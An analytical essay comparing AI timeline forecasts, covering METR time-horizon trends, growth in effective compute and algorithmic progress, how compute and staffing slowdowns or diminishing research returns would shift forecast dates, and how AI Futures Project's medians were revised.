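They used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. That rose to 95% after they adjusted for models trained on more or less data than was optimal for their size.

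The slope was about 0.454, so ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. Doubling the horizon therefore takes log₁₀ 2 / 0.454, or about 0.66 OOMs of compute. Using this figure to convert horizon growth into effective compute growth, then subtracting training compute growth, gave an estimate for algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

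This is the right kind of evidence, but there isn't much of it. Two families of openly available models may not represent the frontier, and the interval for algorithmic progress is too wide to show whether its rate is constant. The slope also flattened a little among the largest models. If the flattening is real, each doubling takes more effective compute than the last, so d is above 1, the opposite of what Lifland expects. He could fairly reply that the models in the study have short horizons and that he expects doublings to get easier mainly at horizons of weeks or months.

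The paper's theory doesn't avoid the identification problem either. It derives a constant slope from the constant growth rates of horizons and compute from 2019 to 2025. If horizon growth has sped up while compute growth has not, the same algebra implies that either the slope has risen or algorithmic progress no longer tracks compute.

### What happened after 2024?

METR's recent measurements suggest that the growth rate has increased. The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which suggested that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

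METR later found a mistake in how it had calculated horizons. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that fixing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The correction has little effect on the growth rate. With a doubling time of 89 days, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. A 20% cut at the end removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. Using METR's data up to April 2026, Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

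The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar change. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its latest estimate is that the best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models were introduced. The index uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* study, which also found a break in April 2024, so the two results count as one piece of evidence.

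The acceleration could be noise, since the measurements contain plenty of it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thinks estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

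Noise can easily hide whether the curve is exponential or superexponential, but it probably didn't create the acceleration. Over two years, horizons double 3.7 times at the 196-day rate and 8.2 times at the 89-day rate, so the latest horizons would have to be too high by a factor of about 22 for noise to explain the whole change. If they are too high by a factor of two, the true doubling time since 2024 is 101 days instead of 89.

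Changes in what METR measures are a more serious concern. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR switched to its new tasks. Changing the test therefore raised the measured growth rate by 26%. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set have measured human times, so the lengths of the others are estimates.

Both sets of tasks give 196 days for the whole series, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because METR used the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both fits, and the earliest models strongly influence the slope of a long trend.

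The measured growth rate also depends on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon of the best models grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, doubling every three and a half months. The 80% horizon, which AI 2027 used, grew more slowly. It rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 26 minutes for GPT-5 less than six months later, a doubling time of about seven months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes 0.6 years of the delay in its forecast to 80% horizons growing more slowly than the AI 2027 model had assumed.

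Some measurement problems may instead make the acceleration look too small. Kokotajlo notes in the same post that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled. More skilled people finish sooner, which would make recent horizon estimates too short.

The two remaining substantive explanations are that effective compute grew faster or that each doubling took less of it. If one doubling takes 0.66 OOMs, as the Llama and Qwen comparison suggests, METR's doubling times imply the following growth rates.

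| Period | Doubling time | Effective compute per year | Algorithmic progress if training compute grew 4.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.2 OOMs | 4x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 OOMs | 16x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.7 OOMs | about 120x |

Algorithmic progress of 16x a year is plausible and close to the 13x implied by the *Rosetta Stone* break. A rate of 120x a year would be twice MIRI's headline figure for catch-up progress, which already overstates progress at the frontier. Faster growth in effective compute can therefore plausibly explain the trend since 2023, but the full 89-day figure is harder to explain this way.

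The scale-up of reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of the faster trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the faster trend to this scale-up and predicts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027.

Easier doublings can also produce an acceleration of about the right size. With d at 0.9, the effective compute needed for a doubling halves every 6.6 doublings, which take three and a half years at 196 days each. The doubling time would therefore have fallen from 196 to 98 days over a few years even if effective compute grew at a steady rate. The change would have been gradual, but METR has too few early models to distinguish it from a sudden one in 2024.

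The Epoch index is evidence against this as the main explanation. Lifland's best guess is that the index rises linearly with log effective compute, and no argument about infinite horizons applies to it. If he is right, the index should speed up only when effective compute growth does, so the 90% increase in the index's growth rate would mean that effective compute growth also rose by 90%. That would account for most of the speed-up in horizons, which grew about 2.2 times as fast when doubling every 89 days as when doubling every 196 days. The rest would be explained if each horizon doubling took only about 14% less effective compute than before.

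This calculation relies on a guess about the index, and the recent models do especially well on the index's mathematics and reasoning tests. It also divides one uncertain ratio by another. Still, it is better evidence than the horizons alone, because it uses a second measure to constrain one of the unknowns. Faster growth in effective compute seems to be the larger part of the explanation. Easier doublings may also contribute, but this is unproven. Kokotajlo reaches a similar view, calling it plausible but unlikely that horizons are already starting to climb towards infinity.

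If he is right, 2024 was a poor year from which to take a fixed rate. Suppose effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before, and a forecaster measures the past in months of growth at the faster rate. The 57 calendar months between GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then count as only about 35. Extending an exponential curve that doubles every 4.5 months back over those 35 months gives GPT-3 a horizon of about 4 seconds.

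With growth held constant, the superexponential curve also gives 4 seconds for GPT-3. Both accounts of the past reproduce GPT-3 equally well, but Lifland's ten-year horizon is 73 months of progress from early 2025 on one and 37 on the other.

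## What happens to a forecast when the growth rate changes?

A wrong growth rate leads to errors about past AI systems in a backcast and to a wrong date in a forecast. Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 model both projected future effective compute, and enough time has passed to check the growth rates they used.

### The rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 3.6x a year. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer data and put actual growth at 10.7x a year. Astral Codex Ten applies his figures to Cotra's report as well.

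| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

*The 2.8x is the figure that the other two assumptions imply.*

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute, but neither allowed for training runs getting longer.

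Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had thought about least. The AlexNet study she relied on implied gains of about 1.7x a year, which she lowered to about 1.3x. That adjustment explains roughly a third of her error on algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AlexNet figure was itself too low because image classification had become an easy target, while researchers at the frontier still had much room to improve.

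Cotra was broadly right that growth would be steady, and her median date of around 2050 still looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance in her report as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6x a year, or 0.56 OOMs, developers need almost 22 years to cover that. At 10.7x, or 1.03 OOMs, they need less than 12. (Cotra averaged over several possible requirements, so her median doesn't follow from this simple division.)

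Her range of dates was also too narrow. She gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that the report used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute instead of ranges that change over time.

AI Futures Project reports a similar correction to Davidson's model. With his original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. Newer data on compute and algorithms move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

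Faster growth explains only part of that move. Astral Codex Ten credits it with the whole change from the old date to 2030, but in Crox's own calculation the new growth rates bring full automation of the economy forward only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gives 2032, and the two together give late 2028. The growth rates account for between three and six years, depending on which change is applied first.

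### When compute and hiring slow down

Cotra and Davidson underestimated growth. A forecaster who extends the growth of the early 2020s indefinitely risks overestimating it, because companies can't keep raising investment and hiring researchers at that pace.

Lifland's schedule of May 2025 has training compute growing 4.5x a year through 2027, then slowing over 2028 to 2031 until it grows only 1.55x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 0.19 OOMs a year instead of 0.65, or 29% of the old pace. Compute contributes 45% of progress in his estimate, so if algorithms keep improving at their old rate, a calendar year then contains

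**12 × (0.45 × 0.29 + 0.55 × 1) = 8.2 2024-months**

Reaching a milestone sixty 2024-months away would take 88 calendar months at that pace. For a year to count as twelve 2024-months again, algorithms would have to improve about 1.6 times as fast as they did in 2024.

Algorithmic progress might well slow down too. Lifland guessed that the number of researchers at the leading companies, adjusted for quality, was growing 50% a year, and that this growth rate would fall to 10% over a few years starting in 2028. He said on AXRP that Anthropic's research staff may have been tripling every year, which couldn't continue into the 2030s. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth in researchers, it would fall to 24% of its old pace. With the compute slowdown as well, a calendar year would contain only about three 2024-months.

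The original AI 2027 model was cruder. Lifland and Jurkovic halved the rate of compute scaling from 2029 and the human contribution to research from about 2028. The effect of the second change was harder to model because AI would also be contributing by then, and it depends on how the two contributions combine. If AI multiplies what people do, halving the human pace halves the total. If AI's work is added to theirs, only the human part is halved. They took the geometric mean of the two results. For example, if research with AI help is going three times as fast as it would with humans alone, the first assumption lowers that to 1.5 times and the second to 2.5, so the model uses about 1.9.

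The effect of a slowdown depends on how much of the distance remains when it starts. The table uses Lifland's ten-year time horizon, counts from April 2025 and excludes any speedup from AI. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute.

| Distance in 2024-months | No slowdown | Compute slows | Compute and algorithms slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (d = 0.9) | May 2028 | May 2028 | May 2028 |
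| 73 (d = 1) | May 2031 | December 2031 | July 2034 |
| 168 (d = 1.1) | April 2039 | August 2043 | October 2061 |

*The slowdown follows a straight line, in OOMs a year, from the start of 2028 to the end of 2031.*

The slowdown barely changes the forecast of someone who thinks doublings of the time horizon are getting easier, but it may add decades to the forecast of someone who thinks they are getting harder. Disagreements about d and about future growth therefore compound each other, even though the two parameters describe different things.

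This also helps explain why Lifland's new schedules barely changed his medians in May 2025. With the time-horizon method, neither the compute schedule nor the labour schedule moved the median. With the gaps method, the compute schedule added two months and the labour schedule added four. Much of the probability fell on dates before the slowdown could have much effect, and the new schedules replaced an assumption that already included a slowdown.

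*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, considers a more severe slowdown, in which investment in computing hardware stops growing. It attributes growth in effective compute to hardware that gets 1.5x better a year, investment that grows 2.5x and algorithms that improve 3x. Together these multiply to 11.25x a year, which the paper rounds down to 10x. Without growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed AI workload at least 4x cheaper to run each year. Over ten years, 4x a year compounds to about a millionfold gain, compared with ten billionfold at 10x a year.

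A million is still a very large number, but the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at 3x a year after investment levels off. If researchers need ever more compute for experiments to maintain that rate, the calculation is much too optimistic.

### If algorithmic progress depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes that possibility to its limit. The paper starts from two premises about the past: that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and that the total compute used for research and training did too. It assumes that the horizon H depends only on effective compute, A × C. If g stands for a growth rate, then

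**g_H = ε × (g_C + g_A)**

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Faster growth in either compute or algorithms makes the horizon grow faster.

The next step replaces g_A. In the equation for producing ideas that the paper borrows from economics, the growth of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If a company keeps experiment compute and training compute in a fixed proportion, both grow at the same rate g, and

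**g_H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Since g_H and g were both constant, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. This is because slower compute growth reduces both the size of training runs and the supply of new ideas.

The paper's model predicts a much larger slowdown than Lifland's accounting does. Suppose horizons double every seven months and compute growth falls to 29% of its old pace. In Lifland's accounting, algorithms keep improving as before, so if they contribute 55% of progress, the doubling time rises to about 10 months. In the paper's model, it rises to 24 months.

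To turn this into dates, the paper uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Compute stays roughly on trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. This moves the forecast date for an AI with a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because 80% horizons are shorter and still have further to grow when compute growth slows.

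The estimated delay depends heavily on the assumption that ε is constant, meaning that every doubling takes the same number of OOMs (d = 1). If ε falls with scale, as the paper's data from the Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest, the estimated delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. If ε rises instead, as Lifland's view of d implies, the paper's main results overstate the delay.

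Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. The paper uses an outside estimate that gives researchers about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experiments one third. With those weights, it finds that halving compute growth alone would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The reduction is still large because compute also determines the size of the training run.

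The paper's starting trend already looks slow. When Lifland recorded his AXRP interview in 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 14 hours. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is three and a half doublings longer. Even at seven months per doubling, horizons would reach a month in two years. That would be 2028, a year before the paper's no-slowdown date. The paper's proportionality could still be right for a slowdown that begins later, but its premise of a constant rate has become harder to defend since horizon growth sped up in 2024.

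A larger limitation is that the main model excludes a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Experiment compute is the model's only input to research, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress. The authors state that the model applies only if compute is the bottleneck, or only until such a takeoff begins.

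### Why twice the research doesn't keep progress twice as fast

The original AI 2027 model had nearly the opposite flaw. It left out diminishing returns to research, so doubling research speed made algorithms improve twice as fast for as long as the higher speed lasted.

In May 2025 Lifland corrected this by assuming that each doubling of cumulative research effort gives the same amount of algorithmic progress. Suppose the cumulative total would double every year without AI, so that each doubling is a year's worth of progress. Then AI permanently doubles the amount of research done each year.

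| Years after AI arrives | Accumulated research, no AI | Accumulated research, with AI | Years of progress, old model | Years of progress, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 3.9 |

In the first year researchers add 2 units of work instead of 1, which raises the total from 1 to 3, or 1.6 doublings. Algorithms improve twice as fast on the day AI arrives, but only a third faster after a year and 7% faster after three. This speedup never puts the field more than one year ahead of where it would have been, however long the AI keeps working.

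To keep algorithms improving twice as fast, accumulated research has to quadruple every year, so AI's multiplier has to rise from 2 at first to 4 after one year and 8 after two. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large AI's contribution is and how fast it is growing.

The correction was the largest of Lifland's changes that month. It moved his median for a superhuman coder 13 months later with the time-horizon method, out of a total shift of 18 months, and 8 months later with the gaps method, out of a total of 15.

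A runaway acceleration is possible despite diminishing returns, because better algorithms can produce better AI researchers. On AXRP, Lifland describes when this would happen. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by β orders of magnitude (the same β as in the ideas equation, with λ set to 1). The same gain lets AI raise the rate of research by M orders of magnitude. If M is greater than β, each gain comes faster than the last, even without more compute.

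Suppose β is 1, so the next tenfold gain needs ten times as much research. If the better AI does research five times as fast (an M of 0.7), that gain takes twice as long as the one before. If it does research sixteen times as fast (an M of 1.2), the gain takes about 0.6 times as long.

Lifland expects research taste to matter most here. Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, so better taste gets more out of every experiment. Faster coding helps less, since a company that can write any program instantly still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's later model, improvements in taste alone don't prevent a slowdown after AI has taken over the research, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the model's simulations, the doublings get faster.

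The compute-slowdown paper assumes that extra research labour can't substitute for experiments, whereas the AI Futures Model lets better research taste partly substitute for them. The model is then used to test whether this substitution is strong enough to outpace diminishing returns.

### Has AI already changed the rate?

Forecasters would like to settle this by measuring uplift, the increase in speed that researchers get from using AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that many AI researchers said AI was speeding up their work, but it considered the size of the speedup unclear.

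Measuring uplift has since become harder. A proper experiment has to compare people who use AI with people who don't. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said METR could no longer really make this comparison because nobody wanted to give up their AI tools. Their reluctance suggests the tools are useful but doesn't show how useful. Lifland had hoped to base a future model on a trend in uplift instead of time horizons.

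Forecasters would need to convert even a good measurement of individual productivity into a speedup in algorithmic progress. Lifland and Jurkovic gave an example in which AI makes many researchers 50% more productive but algorithmic progress only 15% faster, because the researchers still share a limited supply of compute for experiments.

Benchmark scores are a less direct test. Suppose the scores of a company's models began to rise twice as fast while its training compute kept growing at the usual pace. If scores track log effective compute and compute normally contributes 45% of progress, algorithms would have to be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before.

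AI assistance would be an obvious explanation, but it would have to be very strong to account for this by itself. If accumulated research normally doubles every year, it would have to grow about sevenfold to produce 2.8 years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers would have to add six times as much work as usual that year. Some of the increase would probably come from elsewhere, such as more staff, more experiment compute or a new training method that happened to work well. A one-off improvement in training would raise the scores for a while without making later research faster.

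If help from AI caused the faster pace, progress could keep accelerating as the AI improved. If the faster pace came mainly from a new method, growth should slow again once developers had exploited it, as Kokotajlo expects for the scaling of reinforcement learning. *From AGI to ASI* says that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when bottlenecks would slow the resulting feedback.

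### Which inputs moved the dates

The forecasters' revisions show how much a forecast depends on the assumed growth rate. With median settings and superexponential horizon growth, the AI 2027 time-horizon model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the AI Futures Model of December 2025 predicts one in December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

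| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first three rows concern how fast developers cover the distance, and they account for four of the five years. The first row combines the correction for diminishing returns with lower estimates of how much AI helps along the way. Only part of the drop in those estimates comes from the interpolation bug.

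Compute and staffing matter more here than they did in May 2025. A later milestone leaves more time for slower growth to have an effect, so each change that delays the forecast also increases the delay caused by the slowdown.

Lifland didn't fully accept the new model's dates either. It gave him a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, but he moved that to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and training data shortages. The model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. If developers run short of useful data, progress could slow even while compute and research effort grow as projected.

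About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts instead, moving Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. Faster progress during those three months can't directly explain a shift that large, because even twice the expected rate would bring the milestone only three months closer. Nearly all of the change must have come from new estimates of the remaining distance or of future growth.

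Kokotajlo had said in December that he would shorten his forecast if benchmark scores kept rising at their current pace, because he thought the trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He would also shorten it if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled.

AI Futures Project published its second-quarter update late, after finishing a new scenario and changes to the model. This time the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. The forecasters said they were somewhat more confident in those dates because the model and the evidence behind it had improved.
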